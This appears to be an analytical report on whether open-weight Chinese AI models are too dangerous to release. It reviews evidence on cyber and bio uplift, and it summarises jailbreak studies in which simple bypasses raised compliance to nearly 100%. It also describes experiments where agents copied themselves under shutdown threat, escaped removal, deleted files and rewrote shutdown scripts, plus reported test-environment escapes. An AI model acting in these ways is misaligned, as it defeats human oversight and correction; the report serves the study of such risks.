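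The answer changes if the developer plans to keep the same model closed, even with the same 2% chance of danger. An immediate launch is then worth 100 − 2, or 98, because the developer can withdraw the model at any time, and a trial period only adds delay. In this example, the only reason to wait is that the developer cannot undo an open release. Tse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without numbers when they say that a capability acceptable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one.

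The table assumes that the trial always reveals the danger if there is one. If it never did, the developer would still publish the dangerous model after a delay, and staged release would be worth only 50. With these numbers, the trial has to catch at least 26% of serious dangers to justify the delay.

It is uncertain whether real trials do that well. A useful test of an open-weight model has to include what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. Tse and colleagues add that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable.

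Waiting can also give other people time to prepare, a benefit the calculation leaves out. AISI found that the leading open-weight models it tested had hacking abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders who can use the closed models have that long to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model with similar abilities but without the same safeguards. A longer delay would give them more time and might reduce the eventual loss below 2,000.

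The argument also requires that no equivalent model is already public. If one is, anyone who wants the dangerous ability can get it from that model, so withholding a second one prevents little additional harm. Both losses in the table then shrink towards zero, leaving immediate release worth about 100 and staged release about 90. This objection concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. For the same reason, a delay protects people only until a competitor publishes a similar model.

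No developer knows how likely a model is to be dangerous once its weights are released. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the industry has no common standard for deciding when to release an advanced model's weights. Someone who puts the chance of danger at 2% and someone who puts it at 0.2% will reach opposite conclusions from the same reasoning, and the argument from irreversibility does not show which estimate is right.

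Risk also accumulates across releases, because a later harmless release does not undo an earlier dangerous one. Tse and colleagues warn that each release in a series may look acceptable while the total risk becomes substantial. If each of 50 releases has an independent 0.5% chance of being seriously dangerous, there is about a 22% chance that at least one will be.

### Limits of the word "irreversible"

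A developer or a hosting site can still make a published model harder to get. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible, although people can still share the copies they have. Removal may be more effective than the survey by 10a Labs suggests at first, because a few accounts do most of the repackaging. One of the busiest has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Losing the obvious source may be enough to deter casual users, but determined ones will probably keep looking.

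Many people also cannot afford to run the largest models, even if they have the files. If computing gets cheaper, more people will be able to run them, because the weights will still be available.

Published models also matter less as better ones appear, because most users move on and defenders get stronger tools. This may remove much of the danger from hacking, since an old model that finds a certain kind of flaw well is of little use once people have fixed those flaws. But knowledge of how to make a biological weapon does not go out of date in the same way. A model that could give real help with making one would remain dangerous even after it had fallen far behind the frontier, unless society had found other ways to block the attack.

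## What misuse do they fear, and how strong is the evidence?

The London signatories fear cyberattacks and biological attacks most. They consider cyberattacks imminent and expect biological attacks to follow. Tests show that Chinese open-weight models can do a growing share of the work of a cyberattack, and that their safeguards rarely stop a determined user. There is much less evidence that anyone has used these models to do serious harm, or that they could bring a beginner close to building a biological weapon.

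### More attackers and worse attacks

In the statement that Tsinghua University posted, Yao, Zhang and their foreign colleagues argue that AI helps criminals and terrorists in two ways. It enables more people to do harm, which the signatories call "lowering the floor", and it increases the worst harm that anyone can do, which they call "raising the ceiling". Either can happen without the other. A model that guides a teenager through a break-in that professionals already know how to do creates a new attacker without making the worst possible attack worse. A model that helps a few trained biologists design a more dangerous virus increases the worst possible harm, even if nobody else can use its advice.

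The signatories write that some frontier AI systems can already carry out cyber operations that used to take specialists weeks, and can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They say attackers who once picked a single target can now go after many, and far more people could shut down a hospital, a water supply or a power grid. They therefore expect non-state actors "with minimal capacity" to gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year, or by about April 2027. The English text calls some damage "likely", while the Chinese translation says it is now hard to avoid.

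They are more cautious about biology, where they see the same pattern developing more slowly. They write that in two years, frontier models went from well below PhD-level experts to above them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments. In controlled studies, people wrote better virology protocols with a model's help than with the internet alone. By mid-2025, models could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. The signatories' worst fear is a pathogen more dangerous than any in nature, which they say AI may make possible in the near future.

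These claims are all about frontier AI in general. When the signatories met, the strongest systems were closed. AISI had just measured some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two of them, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The forecast could therefore come true without involving any open-weight model. Applying it to open weights requires evidence that downloadable models have similar abilities or will have them soon.

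### Ability, refusal and harm

News reports about dangerous models often confuse three findings: that a model can do a dangerous task, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack; that it fails to refuse when someone asks for help with such a task; and that somebody has used it to hurt people. A model that refuses nothing can be fairly harmless if it is weak. Even if a strong model refuses every harmful request, it is safe only until someone gets around its refusals.

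A model that answers a terrorist's question may not have helped much. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, uses "uplift" to mean what a model provides beyond what a person could find in ordinary public sources. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook has complied with the request but provided almost no uplift.

Ability is the most important of the three when deciding whether to publish weights, because people who have the weights can train the refusals away. Yet outsiders often have little evidence of what a model can do. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. It found published safety results for only 31, and only nine had results by launch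 day. The companies may have run other tests privately, but most public evidence comes from research institutes, governments and security firms.

### Can Chinese open-weight models carry out a cyberattack?

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) reports fairly reassuring results from tests of 18 models, 13 of them open-weight. In some exercises, the model had to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. In others, it had to analyse a weakness and produce a working attack without help. No model crossed the laboratory's yellow line for cyberattacks, its early-warning level, but newer models scored lower on safety in this area than older ones.

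In February 2026, the same laboratory published an update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), on 13 newer models, including the open-weight Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7. It distinguishes between AI that helps a human attacker and AI that runs the whole attack itself. To measure help for humans, the team used the hidden-text exercises. Models quickly solved the easy and medium ones but consistently failed those that required long planning or difficult reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they could not find and correct their own mistakes. To study attacks without human help, the team expanded its set of simulated environments to 32.

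That weakness on long tasks was already shrinking by the summer. AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst with little security knowledge could do to ones that needed more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, at every level of difficulty. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found the two models similar at hacking.

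AISI then gave the models a much longer task called "The Last Ones", an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average. The security firm Irregular found the same pattern in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In one set of long scenarios, GLM-5.2 often completed the scouting or an early break-in but never finished an attack.

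Moonshot's Kimi K3 got further. AISI and CAISI tested it together in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Besides "The Last Ones", they used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The average score for the leading American models comes from Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

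| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Full attacks completed in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best models |

Kimi K3 was well behind the American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which scored 24% on ExploitBench. From its one complete attack, the testers concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. A well-run bank would be a much harder target than the simulated network, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately built in.

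Ten attempts are also too few to say how often K3 would succeed. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 44%. But an attacker can keep trying. If the true rate is 10%, seven attempts give slightly better than even odds of at least one success, although on a real network a failed attempt could alert the defenders. Price is unlikely to stop an attacker. AISI estimated that a full-length run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

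The comparison in the table may make K3 look less worrying than it is. To measure the American models' full abilities, the testers switched off outer safeguards that are on in the public versions. A criminal would have to get past those safeguards to get 28.5 steps of help from an American model. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack in these tests. If the fear is that more people will become attackers, K3 may matter more than a stronger model whose users are monitored, because anyone can use it.

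Opinions differ on how serious the risk already is. Commenting on Kimi K3, Semafor judged that China's open models did not yet appear capable enough to do much damage. A few weeks later, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. Such a warning could also serve to advertise the model's power, but a delay is inconvenient for a company that competes by publishing quickly.

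The newest Chinese test is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on November 26. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it but had no say over the findings. The model can help users find and exploit flaws, but it cannot complete an attack on a live target alone. In all five areas that Concordia AI tested, the model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open-weight and closed models, so the test provides little evidence of how dangerous a downloadable model can be.

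These results partly support the London forecast. A person with little skill can now download a model that does much of the technical work of a simple break-in. But none of these tests shows an open-weight model getting into a well-defended network and staying there unnoticed, as state hackers do.

### How much could they help with a biological attack?

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* supports the signatories' claim that models outperform PhD-level experts. But both texts name the same three tasks in nearly the same words, so the signatories probably relied on the British measurements, and the two should not count as separate evidence. The claim is also about the world's best models, which are mostly closed.

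There is less evidence about Chinese open-weight models. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether models could find errors in laboratory protocols, what they knew about biological and chemical hazards, and whether they refused to share that knowledge. The researchers could not rule out that most of the 18 models had passed the yellow line in biology and chemistry, but they did not show that the models had passed it. They said they would need to study more closely how an attack might happen before concluding more. The February 2026 update did not retest biology, so the laboratory's biology results come from models that are now several generations old.

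In a more recent assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Concordia AI found that the model did better than human experts or other human comparison groups on some biology tests. It concluded that the model may make tasks such as solving laboratory problems and interpreting DNA and protein sequences easier for people who lack the knowledge. These tasks are dual-use, meaning that medical researchers need the same help as someone planning an attack. The model also had extensive knowledge of chemistry, though less of hazardous compounds than the strongest model in the comparison.

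The evidence on biology is weaker than the evidence on hacking. Written tests measure knowledge, but an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The London signatories say only that models can help non-experts with some of the steps, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from the hacking results. The case for caution depends more on how terrible a successful biological attack would be than on proof that an open-weight model could make one possible today.

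### Do the models refuse?

The evidence that safeguards fail is much stronger. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed model, Claude Opus 4.7, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Refusing that often also hinders people who test their own systems for weaknesses, so a perfect refusal score would not be ideal either.

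CAISI's findings on GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model apparently blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than the American models did. It also seemed to resist attempts to trick it better than other Chinese open-weight models did. SaferAI and CAISI used different questions, and a model may refuse an openly dangerous request but answer one that could come from a student.

In May 2026, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI reported its tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026). The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. Three simple methods of bypassing its safeguards raised the success rate to between 98% and 100% in every area. The methods took from 15 minutes to two and a half hours of work, and the quickest had already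 circulated on social media for use on an earlier DeepSeek model. With its safeguards bypassed, the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

Six months later, FAR.AI got almost the same result with the leading open-weight model. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, and with up to 99.4% once the researchers had bypassed its safeguards.

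*Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a bdnews24 article based on BBC reporting, describes how the security firm Mindgard got two Kimi models to give advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Moonshot replied that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in its own tests. The two probably disagree because they tested different things. Both can be right if Moonshot mostly counted direct requests, since Mindgard first got around the models' safety limits. Mindgard's success in getting the advice is not evidence that the advice would work.

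Concordia AI measured the same weakness in the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. This version was much safer than the April one, but its safety scores still fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 under attack, depending on the area. Adding outside guardrails, such as filters, restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Because private copies can run without such guardrails, Concordia AI warns that a model with weaker dangerous abilities may still be riskier to release. It tested the model only through an online service, so its results do not show what someone could do by retraining the weights.

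The safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of ways around those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other closed models do better. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a 6.2% chance of success, according to *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests by the company Gray Swan. That figure is not directly comparable with FAR.AI's results, because the two used different attacks and counted success differently, but it suggests that a developer can make misuse considerably harder while it controls access.

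### Tracking ability and refusal together

Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which gives models a risk index for cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a summary of an early report from the platform, the highest recorded index rose 31% for cyberattacks and 38% for biology within a year. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models kept low scores throughout despite being among the most capable, so the index evidently also reflects how well a model resists misuse. Scores for DeepSeek and Qwen models peaked early and later fell.

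In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving. On August 12, it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. If safeguards had not worsened, the more likely cause is that the models became more capable, which would fit the British and American hacking results. But Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform less than a month earlier, and a change in method may explain part of the increase. The indices also come from tests, not counts of victims, so a tripled index does not mean three times as many attacks.

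### Has anyone been harmed?

At least one real attack has involved a Chinese open-weight model. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that hackers had sent government officials emails containing a malicious program called LAMEHUG. The program used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to generate commands, which it ran on the victim's computer to gather information and copy documents. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

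This case differs considerably from what the London signatories fear. The attackers were probably state hackers, who were already dangerous without AI, and a competent programmer could have written the commands in advance. The model was also far less capable than frontier models. The program accessed it through Hugging Face's online service, where the host could cut off access, so the attackers did not depend on having their own copy. The case shows that attackers use these models, but not that the model let them do anything they couldn't have done without it.

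Two other incidents could be mistaken for misuse. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment, but nobody was using it to attack anyone. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to defend itself when an OpenAI system breached its network.

Webster argues that a dangerous model may not lead to an attack because a criminal would also need expertise and resources. Anthropic announced that Mythos had found old flaws in widely used software, but a skilled team with enormous computing resources had been using it. Webster asks, without answering, whether any group has the expertise, resources and motive to attack China but is held back by the limits of today's open models. His argument is strongest for difficult attacks and weakens as models do more of the work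 themselves, as Kimi K3 did when it completed "The Last Ones".

Serious misuse could also go unnoticed. Anthropic recently said it had found and stopped attempts to use one of its closed models to help develop biological weapons. If the same people had used an open-weight model on a private machine, the attempt might not have become public unless it led to an attack or an arrest. Known cases therefore probably undercount misuse of open-weight models more than misuse of closed ones, though nobody can say by how much.

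The London signatories want societies to prepare before dangerous abilities appear, and they do not base their case on past incidents. For open weights, the need to prepare early follows from their view that release is irreversible. If developers waited for a first serious attack to prove that a model was too dangerous to publish, other attackers would already have copies by then.

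## Could a released model copy itself out of human control?

Some open-weight models can start a working copy of themselves when told to. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported this in December 2024 and announced that AI had crossed a red line. But they had given the models a suitable machine and, in a later study, the login details for another. The Chinese tests did not measure whether a copy could survive on computers whose owners want it removed, which is much harder. Chinese safety researchers also disagree about whether publishing weights adds to the danger.

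### Two kinds of copying

People who download a model and pass the files on decide where each copy goes and whether to run it. This lets more people misuse the model, but whoever runs a copy can still switch it off. In self-replication, an AI system makes a working copy of itself without human help. Only self-replication could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system.

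Weights cannot copy themselves. A language model only produces text, so developers who want it to act on a computer build a program that carries out its commands and reports the results back. The model and this program together are an agent. To replicate, an agent has to get a copy of the weights and the program running somewhere else.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes propensity, whether a system tries to replicate, from capability, whether it would succeed. To succeed, a system must both break into a machine and copy everything onto it. The Fudan experiments mainly tested copying, while later ones at the Shanghai AI Laboratory looked more closely at propensity.

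### Why public weights might matter

To escape its developer, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights. If it copied only the program around them, the copy would still depend on the developer's servers. For example, if OpenAI switched off the server behind one of its models, an agent built on that model would stop, along with all its copies. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, give this dependence as a reason for testing open-weight models.

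An agent built on public weights does not need to steal them to copy itself, because it can use the files on its own machine or download them again. No single operator can shut down every copy, because many companies and individuals run the model independently.

One extra copy is not dangerous in itself. People already download popular open-weight models millions of times a month, so a copy that a model made of itself would hardly change the total. The copy would matter if nobody controlled it and it could keep running. To do that, it would need computing power, a way to pay for or steal that power, and some means of avoiding removal.

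### The Fudan experiments

Pan Xudong and Yang Min led both Fudan studies. Pan later signed the 2025 IDAIS statement from Shanghai.

For the first study, the team built agents from two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They told each agent to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device, gave no instructions on how to do it and did not step in afterwards. A trial succeeded if it produced a separate running copy that could do everything the original could and did not depend on it. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five.

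Neither model refused in any trial, and Pan and colleagues conclude from this that the developers may not have trained them to refuse. In three trials, Llama did not identify what copying itself required. One failed attempt ended when the agent shut down its own model, which it had misidentified as an obstacle.

Llama succeeded in five of ten trials, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The copies in these trials ran on the same computer as the originals. The team reports that an agent had earlier copied itself from one computer to another on a local network, before the researchers moved to a single isolated machine for safety.

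The follow-up paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), covered 32 models from companies including Alibaba, Meta, Microsoft, Google and DeepSeek. This time, the agent had to copy itself into a separate virtual computer on the same physical server. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones had 40 minutes, which the team compares to the time before a human supervisor notices an escape. To confirm success, a tester greeted the copy and checked that it answered.

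Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials. (The paper's discussion section gives the number as nine, but the abstract and results give eleven.) A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion each succeeded in 70% of trials. Qwen2.5 14B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30%.

Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to succeed more often (a correlation of 0.69, where 1 is perfect). The newest models in the study date from January 2025. If the pattern has held, today's open-weight models should be considerably better at the same task.

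OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own models failed at important parts of replication. Pan and colleagues think the companies underestimated what models can do, partly because of the programs the companies built around them. The Fudan program made the model list what it still lacked and plan three steps ahead. This may well have helped, but the tasks also differed. One Google DeepMind task required the AI to write a program that could spread to undefended machines on a network, whereas the Fudan agents received login details.

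The team then tested Qwen2.5 72B in three situations that were more alarming. In one, the agent read a notice that people would permanently shut it down and replace it with a new version. It copied itself to another server, although nobody had told it to replicate. Pan and colleagues call this spontaneous, but they had asked the agent to "try to maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade. An agent that takes such an instruction too literally could do real damage even if it has no wish of its own to survive.

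In another situation, the target machine lacked software or storage space. The agent overcame these problems, at one point by deleting existing files. In the last situation, the testers told the agent to keep its program from being stopped, and it set the program to restart whenever they stopped it. These cases show that an agent can be destructive or hard to stop while following orders.

### What the testers supplied

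The table compares what an agent would need to escape human control with what it had in the March 2025 study's main experiment.

| What an escaping agent needs | What the Fudan agents had |
|---|---|
| A reason to copy itself | An instruction from the testers |
| A way into another machine | Login details from the testers |
| Enough computing power there | A data-centre processor reserved for the copy |
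| The model and its program | All the files, though the list of required software was incomplete |
| Money or stolen resources to keep running | No need for either |
| A way to avoid removal | A time limit, but nobody trying to remove the copy |

The agents needed skill to install the missing software and solve problems as they arose, but copying files on a prepared machine falls far short of surviving against defenders. Pan and colleagues describe a broader test that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed in 2023. In that test, an agent must earn money, buy computing power, install itself on new machines and change its approach when something fails. The main Fudan task covered installation and some of the problem-solving. In their first paper, the team left for future work the harder question of whether an agent could obtain its own resources.

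In the second paper, they argue that getting access to a machine and copying oneself onto it are separate abilities. They add that people already give AI agents access to other computers, for example to help manage servers, and that an agent may find login details in files it reads. This reasonably answers the objection about login details, but they don't address what happens when the machine's owner then notices an unfamiliar program and turns it off.

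The need for login details is also becoming less of an obstacle. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports the first experiment to combine hacking by an AI agent with copying the whole working system. It used two open-weight Qwen3.5 models, with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters. The earlier 70% success rate for Qwen2.5 32B depended on direct access to the target. The newer experiment suggests that an agent may not need to be given access, but breaking in once does not show that the copy would survive an investigation.

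A model's size also affects how easily it could escape human control. A 14-billion-parameter model can run on many more machines than a frontier model, but it is less able to outwit a security team. A frontier model might be better at that, but few computers can run it. Copying Kimi K3's files would take about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the owners of the expensive computers it needs are likely to notice if someone else is using them. An agent could copy only its program and use a hosting company's copy of the model, but it would have to pay, and the company could close its account. If the model is open-weight, though, the agent could try another host.

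The Fudan researchers' conclusions go well beyond their results. In 2024, they warned that AI systems might take over more devices, "form an AI species" and work together against humans. They also said the two models had crossed the red line on self-replication. But the red line agreed at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing concerns copying without human approval and assistance, and the testers had provided both.

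Neither Fudan paper recommends withholding weights, so citing the results in favour of closed release goes further than the papers do. The team calls for international rules and suggests training models to refuse requests to replicate. Such training would offer less protection for open-weight models, because users can train the refusals away. The team also suggests removing material about AI agents from training data, though it admits that this would make models worse at programming.

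### Agents that copy themselves without being told to

In July 2025, Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory reported how agents behave when nobody mentions replication. They put each agent in charge of an online service on a cluster, a group of linked computers whose software can start and stop copies of a program. The service, which included the agent itself, received more requests than it could handle, and the agent had to restore normal performance. The agent had an operations manual and permission to change the cluster. The team ran ten trials with each of 21 versions of open-weight and closed models.

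Many agents started more copies of themselves. This is less alarming than it sounds, because engineers normally add copies when a service is overloaded, and an agent that made exactly three had done what the task called for.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, use the same experiments to argue that success at replication is a poor measure of risk. All four authors also worked on the laboratory's 2026 report, so the paper does not independently confirm the laboratory's results. It separates copies that the task needed from copies that it did not, and combines three figures into a risk score:

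risk = S × (½ × O + ½ × N)

S is the share of trials in which the agent copied itself, and O is the share in which it made more copies than it needed. N is the total number of copies, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that never copies itself scores zero, and one that makes only the copies it needs scores close to zero.

Qwen2.5 72B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in every trial. Qwen made more copies than the task required each time, 66 in all, and scored 1.00. Claude made 20 copies in total, never more than required, and scored 0.05. The formula therefore distinguishes two models that would look equally dangerous by success rate alone.

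The researchers then forbade some of the agents to use the cluster's resources, which made the task nearly impossible to complete properly. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in two trials, down from nine. Qwen3 32B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, still did so in nine. Zhang and colleagues' figures show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped entirely but Claude Sonnet 4 continued to copy itself in all ten trials, although they write that Anthropic's models stopped entirely.

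When the researchers threatened to shut down and replace an agent that failed, o4-mini copied itself in three of ten trials instead of two, and made too many copies in two trials instead of none. Zhang and colleagues see a worrying tendency to ignore limits when survival is at stake, but the first increase could easily be chance, and the second is also weak evidence.

### Copying to avoid termination

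In February 2026, Liu and colleagues published a harsher test, in which an agent had to keep a service available while an automatic process kept removing copies of it. Adding copies in the same place helped only briefly, because the process removed those too. The agent could solve the problem by setting up a separate version of the service elsewhere on the cluster, which the researchers call an escape.

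The results below come from both tests. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 32B versions had step-by-step reasoning switched off.

| Model | Weights | Too many copies under heavy load | Too many copies under threat of removal | Escaped removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Open | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | Open | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 0% | 70% | 70% |
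| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 0% | 90% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 10% | 60% | 20% |

Claude Sonnet 4 looked harmless in the overload test but made too many copies in nine of ten trials of the removal test, in which something kept removing them. Qwen2.5 72B got the highest possible risk score in the overload test and zero in the removal test. A developer who had run only one of the tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models.

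Qwen's score of zero is also questionable. The researchers describe a trial in which it repeatedly requested nine copies, yet their table lists no excess copies for it. The cluster may have removed the copies before anyone counted them, but then the score reflects the outcome more than the model's behaviour.

In the test with removals, 11 of the 21 model versions made too many copies in at least three of their ten trials. This fits Zhang and colleagues' claim that more than half the models show a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. But "uncontrolled" is a strong word, because the agents stayed on a cluster they had permission to manage, and the instructions gave them a reason to act. A company that runs such agents risks wasted computing power and disruption to other services, but it could still turn off the cluster.

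Only seven of the 21 versions ever escaped removal: five of the six closed versions and two of the 15 open-weight ones. An agent built on a closed model could copy its program and keep using the developer's servers, while most of the open-weight agents also had to get the model itself running again. The difference therefore does not show that closed models are more dangerous. The laboratory acknowledges this bias in its 2025 report and notes that it ran the DeepSeek models through DeepSeek's own service, so their copies did not need the weights either. The models in the removal test all date from mid-2025 or earlier.

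The Shanghai researchers are more cautious than the Fudan team about what such tests can prove. In the 2025 report, Liu and colleagues found that no model had crossed a red line, seven months after Pan and colleagues had announced that two already had. The two groups define the red line differently. The Fudan team applied the term to the ability to make a working copy, while the Shanghai laboratory reserved it for unauthorised copying that causes serious, widespread disruption to digital infrastructure. The laboratory said that isolated tests cannot settle whether a model could do that, and called for large, realistic simulations and for judgments by infrastructure engineers and security specialists.

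The laboratory is less clear about which models reach its lower warning level. The report's chapter on replication places AI agents in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger safety measures, but the report's summary puts most models in the green zone and only certain reasoning models in the yellow. Qwen2.5 72B had one of the worst scores, yet it is not a reasoning model.

### Does open release make loss of control more likely?

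Concordia AI worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory on the 2025 report, so it knew about the replication tests when it wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.AI. Tse and colleagues still left loss of control out of their list of risks because they found "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse. However, they kept loss of control among their red lines.

These positions are compatible because the list covers dangers that openness increases, while the red lines describe outcomes that nobody should accept from any model. A system that people cannot stop would be unacceptable even if its weights were private.

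The Fudan results do not contradict the framework either. Pan and colleagues chose models that could run on local machines, so they had no closed models for comparison. The Shanghai tests included both kinds, but under unequal conditions. The argument that public weights make escape easier is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about how the systems work, and no experiment has yet measured the size of the effect. The Fudan team treats the danger as urgent, while Tse and colleagues want evidence before they add it to the list.

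Recent incidents partly support Tse and colleagues. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites Anthropic's closed Mythos model, which escaped from a test environment but did not copy its weights. The most capable models are often closed, so the first serious loss of control could happen inside a company that has not released any weights.

Other parts of the framework are harder to reconcile with the decision. When explaining how to set limits for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues list several possible sources of harm, including a model whose goals differ from what its developer intended. They write that open weights widen the range of threats in every category, and they expect further training by users to produce behaviour that nobody predicted. If they are right, release makes at least one route to loss of control more likely, even if nobody has measured by how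 much.

Concordia AI's own tests provide some further evidence. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script more than three times as often without the provider's filters as with them, and people who run private copies can leave those filters out. The test result falls well short of showing that a model could survive on the internet, and one model is not enough to be conclusive. Still, it gives Concordia AI a reason to study loss of control in open-weight models now instead of waiting for stronger evidence.

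Self-replication currently adds little to the case for withholding weights, which rests mainly on misuse, for which there is better evidence. Models that can copy themselves when told to have been public since 2024, so keeping a new model closed would not remove that ability. The new model might, however, be better at breaking into defended machines, paying for its own computing power and restoring itself after someone deletes it. Developers should test for those abilities before publishing the weights, because they could not withdraw the model if the abilities were discovered later.

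## Which capabilities do they think too dangerous to publish?

Chinese AI safety scientists agree most clearly about two capabilities: strong help with biological weapons, and the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks. Both appear in the red lines that IDAIS participants drew up in Beijing in 2024, in the London statement of 2026 and in the risk frameworks that Concordia AI helped write. But the Beijing red lines apply to every AI system, published or not, and the London signatories asked for limits without setting any. Concordia AI and Z.AI go furthest in explaining how a model could be safe enough to offer as a service and still too dangerous to publish. They offer a method for judging each model, without a cut-off score.

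### Five red lines from Beijing

In March 2024, the participants in Beijing named five things that should be off limits for AI:

- Copying or improving itself. No system should be able to do either unless people explicitly approve and help. IDAIS also counts a system that builds a new one of similar or greater ability.
- Seeking power. No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
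- Helping with weapons. No system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", as Silicon UK quotes the statement, or help them break the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- Attacking computers. No system should be able to "autonomously execute cyber attacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deceiving its makers. No system should be able to mislead them about how likely it is to cross one of the other lines.

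The signatories called the list incomplete and planned to extend it at later meetings. Toby Ord, an Oxford senior research fellow who attended, found "remarkable agreement" on the red lines. The wording may have made agreement easier, since people can accept a ban on "unduly" increasing power without agreeing on what is undue.

None of the five red lines is about publication. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, a summary from FAR.AI, describes the statement as a call to prohibit the development of systems that cross them. On that reading, a company could not keep such a model even on its own servers. The lines are therefore little help with the harder cases, where a developer could reasonably sell access to a model but perhaps should not release its weights.

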